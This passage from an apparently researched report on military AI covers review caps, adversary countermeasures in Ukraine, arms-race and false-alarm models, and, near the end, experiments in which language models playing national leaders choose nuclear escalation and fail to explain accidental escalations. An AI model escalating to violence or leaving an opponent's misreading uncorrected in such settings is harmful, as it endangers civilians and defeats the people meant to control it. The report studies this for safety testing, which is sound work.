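recommendations an hour, which is 40 for one reviewer at 90 seconds. Headquarters should get t from the time that reviewers need to catch planted errors, because otherwise it can raise the cap simply by assuming a faster check. Recommendations above the cap should wait or expire, never pass automatically. Directive 3000.09 has no such cap. A fixed cap would be dangerous in a massed attack, so the airfield needs a separate mode for that.

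A **reversible default** is what the system does when nobody answers in time. For a fixed target, the default should be to hold fire and keep watching, because the force can still strike later. Against an approaching drone, jamming is usually easier to undo than firing an interceptor, although it can disrupt a helicopter's navigation or alarm the government across the border. Under a comparable rule in the directive, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the commander's intended time and area must end it or get further input from the operator.

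Under a **delegation that lapses**, the decision returns to a person unless someone renews the delegation. The airfield commander could allow the system to fire on its own for 30 minutes during a massed attack, only at objects below a certain size and only outside the air ambulance's route. Hegseth's memo similarly uses interim and time-limited approvals for fielding, though their purpose is to get systems into use sooner.

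| Limit | What it prevents | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on rate | More recommendations than people can check | Headquarters assumes a shorter check and raises the cap |
| Reversible default | Silence counting as approval | Waiting is itself dangerous, or the "reversible" action does lasting harm |
| Delegation that lapses | An emergency measure becoming permanent | Commanders renew it without looking at the results |

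Renewing a delegation can itself become a habit. A 30-minute delegation needs 23 renewals to last a 12-hour night, and by the tenth the commander may be giving them as little thought as the operator gives the recommendations she receives. Each renewal should therefore depend on a condition that could fail, such as radar still showing a massed attack. For delegations that last weeks, the condition could be that operators have rejected at least nine in ten planted errors since the last renewal. If they have rejected fewer, the delegation ends and they receive fewer recommendations until they reach that rate.

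## Adversary loops: countermeasures and imitation

Planted errors test whether operators still catch the kinds of mistake testers have thought of. An enemy who changes methods can cause other kinds, so operators may keep passing the test while the system gets worse at its job. A rival state may also copy the system or drop limits on its own weapons. The war in Ukraine provides most of the public evidence on both reactions.

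### A guided shell that stopped hitting

The best-known case of a countermeasure in that war involves the Excalibur, a GPS-guided American 155 mm artillery shell. It isn't an AI system, but its record shows how quickly an enemy can undo a good test result. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, reported in 2014 that the latest version was 97 per cent reliable, against a requirement of 90 per cent.

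A confidential Ukrainian report covered nearly 3,000 Excalibur shells fired between December 2022 and August 2023. According to Kyiv Post, the hit rate fell from 55 per cent in January to 6 per cent in August, so gunners went from needing about two shells per hit to about 17. The American figure measures something different, because a shell can work as designed and still miss. The fall within the Ukrainian data is therefore the better guide to what the enemy achieved.

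The August figure is uncertain. Sun Journal, which reprinted the Washington Post's investigation, reports that crews fired far fewer shells later in the period and that observers did not see many of them land. If observers saw only 50 shells in August and three hit, the true rate would probably lie between 1 and 17 per cent, still far below January's. A small sample alone would not explain the fall, although the shells that observers saw may have differed from the rest.

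The cause of the fall is less certain. Ukrainian analysts blamed Russian GPS jamming, but other Western guided shells also became less effective, including some that do not use GPS, and the Post could not establish why. The Japan Times (2024) carries a separate account by New York Times reporters, who saw one of two confidential reports. Their account supports the Post's description of the Ukrainian findings but adds no independent measurement.

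Accounts also differ on the speed of the decline. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Congress in writing that effectiveness fell from 70 to 6 per cent in six weeks, as quoted in Isegoria's blog post *the peak efficiency of a new weapon system is only about 2* (2024). In his spoken testimony, reposted in the forum thread *Ukraine War Thread Part 2*, he said it took "a matter of a few months". If the hit rate fell by the same proportion each week, it halved about every nine and a half weeks on the Ukrainian figures and every 12 days on Patt's written ones, so a quarterly review would be too slow in either case.

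### Repairs and renewed countermeasures

An adversary may step up its countermeasures after the supplier responds, as happened with the JDAM, a kit that adds satellite guidance to ordinary bombs. Its arrival in February 2023 surprised the Russians, but its success rate dropped within weeks. According to Sun Journal, bombs in that period missed by between 20 metres and 1.2 kilometres. The United States and the manufacturers supplied more resistant guidance in May, but Russian forces stepped up their countermeasures over the summer, and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July.

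The hit rate was above 60 per cent for much of the year, so an annual average could have looked acceptable while hiding the low rate in July. The distance of the misses matters more for safety than their number. A circle with a radius of 1.2 kilometres covers about 4.5 square kilometres, and near the front that area could include a village or friendly troops.

A supplier can't control how long the enemy takes to find a countermeasure, but it can shorten the repair. Suppose a weapon hits 60 per cent of its targets for six weeks, until the enemy adapts, and then 10 per cent until a repair arrives. If the repair takes 12 weeks, the average over the cycle is 27 per cent. If it takes two weeks, the average is about 48 per cent. Ukrainian officials complained that the process for getting such repairs was too bureaucratic. An American official said that some repairs had taken only hours or days,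 but gave no examples.

Some weapons resisted jamming better. Ukrainian analysts found that nearly 90 per cent of GBU-39 bombs dropped from aircraft hit their targets, and officials described the British Storm Shadow missile as less vulnerable because it uses two other navigation systems alongside GPS. The effect of jamming also depends on the target. Jamming made some HIMARS rockets miss by 15 metres or more. A miss of that size may not matter against a large ammunition depot, but a rocket aimed at a pontoon bridge would land in the water.

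Estimates of how long an advantage lasts therefore vary with what people are timing. Patt put the peak of a new weapon's performance at about two weeks. In 2024, Ukrainian officials expected weapons that were effective at the time to become much less so within a year. A more recent analysis from CEPA, a Washington think tank, cites analysts' estimates that a cycle of tactical and technical development took "just a few weeks" in the winter of 2025–26. The range of three to eight weeks in the airfield's loop register is consistent with the CEPA figure, but the published estimates are too rough to confirm it.

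Frequent drone flights give both sides many chances to learn. The Australian Army Research Centre puts Ukraine's drone use at about 10,000 a month in 2024 and more than 200,000 a month in 2025. A supplier's trial may include a few hundred flights, while Russian units can observe which of these far more numerous operational flights get through.

### How jamming pushed target selection on board

Jamming a drone's control link cuts the drone off from its operator. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* (October 2026) reports that many radio-controlled drones now fail before they reach their targets. Both armies responded with *last-mile autonomy*, in which the operator picks a target and software steers the drone for the final seconds, even if the link is lost. The next step is to send the drone to an area and let its software choose the target.

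Drone navigation has also changed in response to countermeasures. Russia's V2U drone compares its camera's view with stored pictures of the terrain. Ukrainian intelligence thinks this is probably a response to the jamming of satellite signals, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. Horowitz's *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* likewise describes greater autonomy as a way for Ukrainian drones to avoid Russian jamming.

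Autonomy is one of several ways to counter jamming. Russia was the first to use, on a large scale, drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which an enemy cannot jam. It also uses mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay each other's signals. Both methods can keep an operator in control, so the decision to let software select targets also depends on range, cost and policy.

The cost argument is strong if suppliers' figures are right. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, says its autonomy module raises hit rates two to five times and adds 10 to 20 per cent to the cost of a drone. That would cut the cost of each hit by 40 to 78 per cent. Ukraine's defence ministry says successful strikes with AI guidance rose tenfold between January and September 2026, but part of that rise may come from flying more of these drones, so it doesn't confirm the company's claim.

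Jamming has so far been less effective against AI-guided drones that need no link. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, judged in July 2026 that Russian electronic warfare had failed to keep pace with them. Even where jamming fails, the enemy can still shoot at the drone, hide the target or deceive the camera.

For a safety case, losing the link between drone and operator can matter more than losing accuracy. Suppose a drone's software locks on to the wrong object in 20 of every 1,000 flights, and an operator who can see the video calls off 18 of those attacks. If jamming then cuts the link in 60 per cent of flights, she can call off only about seven, and 13 go ahead instead of two. A claim that relied on her ability to abort would be false, even though neither the software's accuracy nor her judgement has changed.

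The same change can undermine the counter-drone system at the airfield. Suppose its jammer brings down 80 per cent of radio-controlled drones and none that steer by camera. When 90 per cent of incoming drones use radio, jamming stops 72 per cent of them. If the enemy reduces that share to 30 per cent, jamming stops only 24 per cent. The airfield's radio receiver also has nothing to detect when a drone steers by camera, so the operator loses one of the facts she could use to check a recommendation. She must also rely more on interceptors, which are more dangerous to a misidentified helicopter than jamming is.

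### The strike of 6 July 2026

On 6 July 2026, about six small Russian drones flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front line. One hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. It killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy.

The New York Times reported in August that operators had sent the drone to the petrol station and that its software then chose what to hit, most likely propane tanks. The account rests on Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and forensic investigators, as Meduza's *NYT* (2026) explains. They may well be right, but they belong to one side in the war, and their evidence supports some parts of the account better than others:

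- **Nobody was steering by radio.** Investigators found no antennas for an operator's signals, and the drones transmitted nothing. As Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out, this would also be true of a drone on a programmed route.
- **The drones carried a computer that could run image-recognition software.** Reporters photographed Nvidia Jetson Orin modules in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed that it makes them, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. That identifies the hardware but not what it was doing.
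- **The software selected targets.** Ukrainian experts said they had read an unencrypted module and found terrain images and code for recognising certain kinds of object. This is the most direct evidence, and it depends on their reading of the code.

The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article. Rzeczpospolita reports that Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, said the strike would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from such a Russian drone if the findings hold. Some other coverage omits that condition.

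There is good evidence that Russia is testing drones that can choose their own targets, but weaker evidence that this drone did so on this flight. The evidence does not show that the software mistook people for propane tanks. The Insider reports that the drone failed to get round a building, so the immediate cause of the deaths may have been poor steering. People had also chosen to send it to a petrol station. A safety case that examined only the classifier's error rate would miss both the steering and the choice of destination.

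Residents of Zaporizhzhia have already responded by hanging plastic sheets at an angle over gas tanks to confuse the drones' cameras, according to 24ur's *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*. Nobody has shown publicly that this works. If it does, a drone might fly on without attacking, or its software might pick another object that resembles a tank. The drone's developers would need to test which of these happens.

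Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said that Ukraine is running its own tests in Russian-annexed Crimea of AI that selects targets independently. By late August, Meduza had found no reports of deaths from attacks in these tests.

### How rivals copy a system

A rival can copy the parts, the software or the way a force uses them. The parts are easy to get. Nvidia's Jetson Orin modules start at $249, and Ukrainian intelligence says they have also turned up in a variant of the Shahed attack drone and in a cruise missile. Nvidia does not sell them in Russia, but resellers do (Ruberry, 2026, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*). According to Hindustan Times, neither of the two main export-control regimes for missiles and dual-use goods covers autonomy software for small drones or the chips that run it.

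Software is harder to buy, but an enemy can recover it from a crashed drone. Because the module in Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted, Ukrainian experts could study what the drone was looking for. Encrypting a module makes it harder for an enemy to copy it or design a decoy. But if this module had been encrypted, outside investigators would have had much less evidence of how the drone chose its target.

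Forces also copy each other's organisation. Russia created a separate branch for uncrewed systems in November 2025. RazomUA's *Why Ukraine's Advantage in Long-Range Drones Is Melting Away* quotes the Ukrainian analyst Badrak, who says Russia was "essentially following Ukraine's blueprint". This is one side's interpretation, and Russia had its own reasons to reorganise.

### Richardson's model

In the 1930s the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson described arms races with a pair of equations. If x and y are the two states' levels of arms, then

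rate of change of x = ay − mx + p

rate of change of y = bx − ny + q

Here a and b measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms, while m and n measure how much the costs of keeping its own arms restrain each state. The constants p and q stand for the arms each state would build whatever the other did, for instance because of an old grievance.

The first state stops building when its rate of change is zero, which happens at x = (ay + p)/m. Each extra unit of the rival's arms therefore raises the level at which it stops by a/m. The rival's response is b/n in the same way, and the loop gain is the product of the two:

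g = (a/m) × (b/n) = ab/mn.

Richardson's stability condition is that ab is less than mn, meaning that the two states' combined restraint exceeds their combined reaction. The gain is then below 1, so the levels settle.

If each side adds 80 per cent as many armed drones as the other just added, as in the earlier example, the gain is 0.64. A first increase of 100 then grows to about 278, and the rival adds about 222. If each side adds 110 per cent as many, the gain is 1.21 and both totals grow without limit.

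| Round trips completed | First state's increase if each answers 80% | First state's increase if each answers 110% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 164 | 221 |
| 2 | 205 | 367 |
| 5 | 259 | 1,018 |
| Eventually | 278 | No limit |

A third state can make a stable arms race unstable. Suppose each of three states responds to every increase by either of the others with an increase half as large. Any two of them alone would have a gain of 0.25 and would soon settle. With all three, if one state adds 100, the other two add 50 each. In the next round, the first state adds 25 in response to each of the others, and they each add 25 in response to each other. The total therefore grows by 100 in every round.

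Secrecy can have a similar effect, because states respond to what they believe a rival has. If each side matches 80 per cent of what it believes the other has added, but overestimates that amount by a quarter, it actually matches 100 per cent. The loop gain rises from 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8) to 1, and the race no longer levels off. A state that underestimates its rival would respond less, so secrecy can also slow a race. In 2019, Feldman and colleagues warned that secret development of autonomous weapons creates the conditions for an AI arms race.

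### Evidence for and against an arms race

In Ukraine, the evidence that each side reacts to the other is strong. *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Zagorodnyuk, 2026) describes intense technological competition in which both sides keep innovating and adapting. The bombs, the jamming and the drones without antennas fit that description. But these are wartime responses, so they are weak evidence of how strongly states react to each other in peacetime.

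Budgets elsewhere are rising. War on the Rocks reports that Britain plans to spend over $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030, and that NATO members aim to spend 3.5 per cent of national output on core defence by 2035. In June 2026 the US Air Force ordered two types of uncrewed jet into production, aiming for more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. In January, Chinese state television claimed to show one soldier controlling more than 200 drones, but nobody has independently verified this.

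These plans are consistent with a race, but they are not enough to estimate its gain. NATO's target covers all core defence spending, not just AI. Two states could also each raise spending by 10 per cent a year because drones have become cheaper and more useful, even if neither state was watching the other. To estimate a/m, an analyst would need to find out how much spending one state added *because* the other had done so, for example by comparing its plans before and after it learned of an unexpected rival system.

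Debates about limits give more direct evidence of motive. The British official who argued for dropping human target selection reasoned that adversaries would not keep it, which is the reasoning behind reciprocal deployment. Semafor reports that other NATO countries are also debating looser constraints, though debate does not show that policy has changed. Feldman and colleagues thought pressure to match adversaries would lead to fully automated systems unless a treaty prevented it.

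States have limited dangerous weapons before. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites Cold War treaties that restricted missile defences, reduced warheads and eliminated whole classes of nuclear weapons. In Richardson's terms, such agreements weaken the reaction or strengthen the restraint. But they can end, as the New START treaty on American and Russian warheads did in February 2026.

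Inspectors would find a limit on autonomy harder to check than a limit on missiles. Fujimoto and Benz describe two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, only one of which was banned by treaty. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. A drone that picks its own targets may have the same airframe, camera and computer as one whose operator picks them, and differ only in software that its owner can change. A government that can't tell which kind its rival has may assume that the rival's drones pick their own targets.

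Hindustan Times reports that in early September governments agreed on a text about what autonomous weapons are and what limits should apply to them, but had not published it. The 128 parties to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons will meet in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to discuss whether to negotiate binding rules. Ukraine's defence ministry says that a person still decides whether to use its AI-guided drones.

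On this evidence, a safety case can treat the enemy's countermeasures as an expected loop with a delay of weeks to months. It should record the gain of peacetime reciprocal deployment as unknown, because nothing published shows whether it is above or below 1. The gain of 0.64 is only an example.

### Battlefield data from allies

Data from a current war can help a supplier keep up with an adversary's countermeasures. On 24 August 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed an agreement making Britain the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs. War on the Rocks reports that Britain will be able to train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data and will support Ukrainian research and development in return. A British supplier could then train a classifier on real decoys, damaged vehicles and bad weather that a trial range cannot easily reproduce.

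The data will age as Russian forces change their methods. If they replaced a tenth of their vehicle disguises and routes each month, only about 28 per cent of those in the data would still be in use after a year. Results from Zaporizhzhia may also apply poorly to another country, season or enemy. The safety case should therefore state when and where the data were collected and who confirmed the labels, because an ally's log can contain the same self-confirming errors as the airfield's.

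Sharing can spread weaknesses too. Feldman and colleagues warn that a military that relies on one best model has a predictable single point of failure. If several allies train similar models on the same data, a decoy that works against one may work against all of them. Countermeasures can also spread among opponents. A Ukrainian official told the Post that Russia "definitely" shares what it learns with China, though he offered no public evidence and added that China follows the war in any case.

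### What a supplier can claim

A supplier can test its product against known countermeasures and control how fast it repairs faults. But it can't promise that an enemy will keep using those countermeasures, and it has no authority over how a government responds to a rival.

| Matter | What a supplier can claim | What only a defence ministry can state |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Hit rate and largest miss under listed types and strengths of jamming | Which jamming the enemy is using now |
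| Lost control link | What the drone does next, and how often it did so in tests | Whether it may attack without a link |
| Repair | Time from a usable report of a fault to a tested fix | Who reports faults from the front, and who suspends use until the fix arrives |
| Capture | How well the software resists copying from a recovered drone | Whether to risk losing the system near the enemy |
| Shared data | What data it used, and how it checked the labels | Which allies may use the data, and for what |
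| Reciprocal deployment | Which uses its software or contract prevents | How rivals are likely to respond, and which limits will stay in force if they drop theirs |

Even the supplier's column needs better tests than the industry now has. The Strategist quotes Yaroslav Azhnyuk, chief executive of The Fourth Law, as saying that the industry needs standard benchmarks for how AI drones perform in battle. Until it has them, suppliers who make claims such as "two to five times the hit rate" should state the jamming, targets, operators and dates of the comparison. They should also report the result under the worst jamming they tested, since the enemy has a strong incentive to create those conditions.

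Some suppliers set their own limits. Hindustan Times reports that when the Pentagon pressed AI companies to allow all lawful uses of their models, Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. This restricts only that company's product, and the military can buy another. If a safety case depends on a person choosing every target, its author needs the ministry to confirm in writing that this rule will still apply when jamming cuts the link or an enemy abandons the same rule.

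## Crisis loops between states: signals, false alarms and escalation

An arms race takes years, but a rival government can react within hours to a single act by a military AI system, such as an alert, a movement of forces or a strike. The rival reads the act as a sign of what the other side intends and responds. To the first side, that response then looks like proof that it was right to worry.

In the airfield's crisis loop, jamming alarms the neighbour, which sends patrols, and the patrols lead to more jamming. Each headquarters sees its own actions as defensive and keeps gathering evidence that the other side's actions are not.

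If each extra hour of jamming leads to 0.6 extra patrols, and each extra patrol leads to 1.5 more hours of jamming, the loop gain is 0.9. An initial ten extra hours of jamming eventually grow to 100 in total. If each extra patrol instead leads to two more hours of jamming, the gain is 1.2, and the growth continues until someone changes the rules or has no more aircraft to send.

Strategists call this *inadvertent escalation*, because each side does what it meant to do but provokes a reaction it did not want. In *accidental escalation*, the act is a mistake, such as an interceptor fired at a patrol aircraft. The other side sees only the act, so it may respond to both in the same way.

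It is unclear how much AI adds to this old problem. CSIS lists several ways it could, including the speed of autonomous weapons and planners' reliance on brittle recommendations they cannot inspect. Research for the US Air Force by RAND, an American policy institute, found that a single technology typically enables a failure of deterrence but is not its main cause. It found the greatest risk where several technologies together worsen the classic causes. A misread alert is one of those causes, and the probability involved can be calculated.

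### What an alarm is worth

Suppose an AI warning system raises the alarm on 99 per cent of days when an attack is under way, and on one in 1,000 days when there is no attack. Even with error rates this low, how far officials should believe an alarm also depends on how often they expect attacks.

Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on about 0.1 per cent of days without one. If a state's leaders expect an attack on one day in 10,000, a million days would include 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 1,000 false alarms on the other 999,900 days. Only 99 of roughly 1,100 alarms would be real, so the chance of an attack given an alarm would be about 9 per cent.

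If officials expect an attack on one day in 100, a million days would include 10,000 attacks. The system would detect 9,900 and raise 990 false alarms, so an alarm now means about a 91 per cent chance of attack.

| Expected frequency of attacks | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| 1 day in 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 day in 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 day in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 day in 100 | 91% |

The same result is easier to use in the form of odds:

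odds of attack after the alarm = odds before it × (0.99 / 0.001) = odds before it × 990.

The multiplier of 990 is a property of the system that testers can try to measure. The odds of an attack before the alarm are a political judgement, with no past frequency to base them on when both states are nuclear powers.

Even the system's part is hard to establish. By the calculation used for the clean tracks, testers would need about 3,000 quiet days without a false alarm, or more than eight years, to show with 95 per cent confidence that the false-alarm rate is below one in 1,000 days. If the contractor retrains the software every month, each new version starts with no test record.

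Adding more systems can make each alarm less informative. Suppose a headquarters has ten such systems, their errors are independent, and it reacts to an alarm from any one of them. It would get a false alarm about every 100 days. If attacks are expected on one day in 10,000, the chance that an alarm is real falls from 9 per cent with one system to 1 per cent with ten.

### When the tension is a reaction

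Officials often judge an attack more likely because the other side has gone on alert. That is reasonable if the alert is evidence of a plan to attack, but the other side may only be responding to an alert by the officials' own forces.

Raising the estimated chance of attack from one day in 10,000 to one day in 100 would be justified only if the rival's alert were about 100 times more likely when it was planning an attack than when it was not. If a rival planning an attack would go on alert 95 per cent of the time, and a peaceful but frightened one would answer its neighbour's alert with its own 90 per cent of the time, an alert is only 1.06 times as likely from the attacker as from the peaceful rival. An alarm that meant a 9 per cent chance of attack before the alert therefore still means less than 10 per cent after it, rather than the 91 per cent implied by the one-in-100 estimate.

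The mistake here is to treat one side's own action as evidence about the other. It can repeat, because officials who now believe the alarm raise the state of alert, and the rival responds again.

A rival's alert can make war more likely even if the rival has not planned an attack. Frightened governments sometimes strike first, and forces on alert have more chances to make mistakes. Officials should therefore take the danger seriously without treating the alert as proof of a plan. The difference matters because standing down may calm a frightened rival but could expose them to one that had planned an attack all along.

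The airfield could estimate how strongly its neighbour reacts to jamming by comparing the number of patrols on the day after jamming with the number on other days. If the averages are 4 and 2.5, the difference is 1.5 patrols. Jamming may not cause all of that difference, because the neighbour could be sending both the drones and the patrols for reasons of its own. A better estimate would compare patrols after nights when the airfield jammed drones with patrols after nights when it brought down a similar number with interceptors, although interceptors may alarm the neighbour too.

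### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a command centre near Moscow, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He told them it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flare of missile engines.

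Petrov later gave several reasons for his decision. He thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. He also said he had never been sure.

The first of those reasons can outweigh a high expectation of attack. Suppose officials expected an attack on one day in 100, so that an alarm meant a 91 per cent chance of attack. Suppose also that only one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, while every false alarm showed only a few. The multiplier then falls from 990 to 9.9, and the chance of attack drops back to 9 per cent. The radar helped because the reflections that caused the satellites' false alarm could not also cause one on the radar.

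Tension was high that month for several reasons, including American plans to station new missiles in Europe and the reaction to a Soviet fighter shooting down a Korean airliner on 1 September, which killed all 269 people on board. American anger over the airliner was not evidence that the United States was about to launch missiles.

Petrov's decision is a single case, and another officer might have passed the alarm on, so it is weak support for accounts that treat it as a victory for human judgement over machines. Engineers could also have designed the software to take account of the number of missiles. Petrov's advantage was that he could use knowledge the designers had left out and was free to reject the system's warning.

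### A threat that nobody can call back

A government can use autonomy to show commitment, because a threat is more believable when the government making it cannot easily back down. The economist Thomas Schelling compared a nuclear crisis to two climbers tied together on a cliff. Either climber can frighten the other by moving closer to the edge, even though a fall would kill both.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, apply this idea to automated nuclear launch. Their historical example is the Soviet system known as Dead Hand, which used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost contact with the country's leaders, it passed authority to launch from them to an officer in a protected bunker, so a person still made the final decision.

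Schwartz and Horowitz gave British members of parliament and two samples of the British public a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and warns NATO not to help. They varied the wording of the Russian threat at random. Explicit nuclear threats were more credible than vague ones. They also found some evidence in all three samples that automating the threat made it more credible or more effective, but they describe that evidence as somewhat inconsistent.

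Automation could also backfire, because an automated threat made the public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament than a vague threat did. The public also thought that automated threats were more likely than other explicit threats to lead to accidental nuclear use, but the members of parliament did not. The survey asked about an imaginary crisis, so it is better evidence of how people judge a threat than of what a government would do.

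Automation also cannot serve as a signal unless the other side knows about it. A commander who sets the airfield's system to fire without approval might mean this as a warning. But the radar and interceptors would look the same as before from across the border, so the neighbour would discover the change only when the system fired.

### Acts that nobody may have ordered

Autonomy can also make it hard to tell whether anyone ordered an act. If a drone that plots its own route crosses a border, its government may have sent it, its software may have made an error, or jamming may have pushed it off course. In the last case, the state that treats the intrusion as hostile may have caused it with its own jamming.

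A government can take advantage of this doubt by sending a drone on purpose and blaming a malfunction. If it does so often, its rivals will stop believing the excuse, even when a malfunction is real. A record of what the software did would help, but the government may not want to show it to an adversary.

### Losses without deaths

The loss of a drone can be easier for a government to tolerate than the loss of a crewed aircraft, because nobody dies. In June 2019, Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump approved strikes in response and then called them off, saying they might have killed about 150 people. He also said it would have made a big difference if a crew had been on board.

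Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran similar fictional crises with different groups of national security professionals, varying whether the aircraft they lost had a crew. Groups that lost a drone chose milder responses than groups that lost a crewed aircraft. This comparison is more informative than a single case, but a few groups in a fictional crisis cannot show how a government under public pressure would behave.

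Governments may also take more risks when losses matter less to them. Suppose a state loses two crewed aircraft a year near a rival's border and retaliates 40 per cent of the time, an average of 0.8 retaliations a year. If it switches to drones, flies more often and loses ten a year, retaliating for only 10 per cent of them would still raise the average to one a year.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a RAND wargame in which both sides had many autonomous systems. Players changed how much autonomy their systems had to show resolve, and the speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. One game can show that such a path is possible, but not how likely it is. Wong and colleagues recommend running more wargames and assessing the escalatory potential of new systems and new ways to use them.

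### Language models as national leaders

Wargames with experts are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to use language models instead. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. In each simulation, copies of one model played eight nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. Another model described the consequences.

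All five models escalated at first. According to Fujimoto and Benz's summary, the models chose peaceful actions more often than escalatory ones, but most occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation. Those models are now several generations old, but Fujimoto and Benz report similar results from a 2025 study of 12 newer ones.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action that did not have to match it. Neither saw the other's choices until both had chosen.

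Payne also added accidents. When a player chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with a more extreme one. The player was told that the escalation was an accident, but the opponent saw only the action.

### What the 95 per cent counts

News coverage of this experiment centred on the figure of 95 per cent, which has two meanings in Payne's paper. Payne gives it first as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts and shows of force, and later as the share in which at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) repeats both without explaining the difference.

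The 21 games had two players each, or 42 in all, and Payne's percentages for each model imply that 41 of them signalled and 32 used tactical weapons. Both sides therefore signalled in 20 games, or 95 per cent. At least one side could also have used tactical weapons in 20 games, even though about a quarter of players never did. Payne reports that nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of games, and it is wrong to restate this as models using nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time.

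The models reached full strategic nuclear war three times, but in two of those cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, which the program then escalated as an accident. Payne counts all three, so the figure for tactical nuclear use may also include actions that crossed the threshold only by accident.

### How far the games can be trusted

One rule of Payne's game rewarded escalation. After each turn, the side that had taken the more aggressive action gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession. Payne calls this puzzling and suggests that the models' training may explain it, but the scoring is a simpler possible explanation.

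The effect of deadlines is a more useful finding for testers. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and all of its games with one. Gemini's output twice cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint shortly before GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear attack against Gemini. The deadlines were part of the scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate their effect from that of the other scenario details. Still, a model that passes a test without a deadline may behave differently with one, and military crises usually have deadlines.

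The accidents are the closest match to the crisis loop. At least one happened in 18 of the 21 games. The instructions prompted the models to consider telling their opponent that an escalation had been unintended, but none explicitly did. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate, which Payne compares to the human habit of blaming other people's character for what circumstances caused. But most escalations in the games were deliberate, so a player who assumed intent would usually have been right. The models' failure to explain their accidents is more worrying, because only the side that had the accident could have corrected the opponent's mistake.

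Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding and that newer models will replace the ones he tested. The games also cannot show whether real leaders would behave the same way.

### Instructions that reduce escalation

Simple changes to how people use a model can make it less aggressive. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of Rivera's experiment with Mistral-7B, a small public model with little safety training. They scored every action on a scale from −2 (for moves such as opening peace talks) to 60 (for a nuclear attack) and ran each version ten times.

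With the usual settings, the average score was 6.37. Reducing the model's *temperature*, which controls how random its answers are, from 1 to almost 0 cut the score by 48 per cent. Asking the model to write down ways to reduce the risk before it acted cut the score by 57 per cent. Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8 per cent, so asking the model to think about de-escalation seems to have mattered more than giving it information.

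Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results support using better instructions, but not relying on them. Even with the de-escalation request, tension rose to an average score of 6.5 on the last day, compared with 11.1 without it. Nuclear attacks disappeared with the request, but seeing none in ten simulations is compatible with a true rate as high as one simulation in four. Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so a model that gave in would have scored well.

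The paper's experiment used one model, and other research suggests that models differ a lot. The paper describes a study of seven models by Jensen and colleagues, in which one version of Llama escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain, which is especially relevant to British users.

### Players and advisers

A strong objection to these experiments is that nobody plans to let a language model lead a country. In the RUSI commentary *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, the researcher Leo Keay argues that abstract games between models offer limited insight into real escalation. He ran hundreds of simulations of more specific scenarios, including a war over Taiwan in 2030, with military doctrine and historical cases as background. The simulated leaders tended to use nuclear weapons first when they were about to lose a campaign,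 and that use usually remained limited. Keay sees AI as a way to explore how a crisis might unfold, with people making the decisions.

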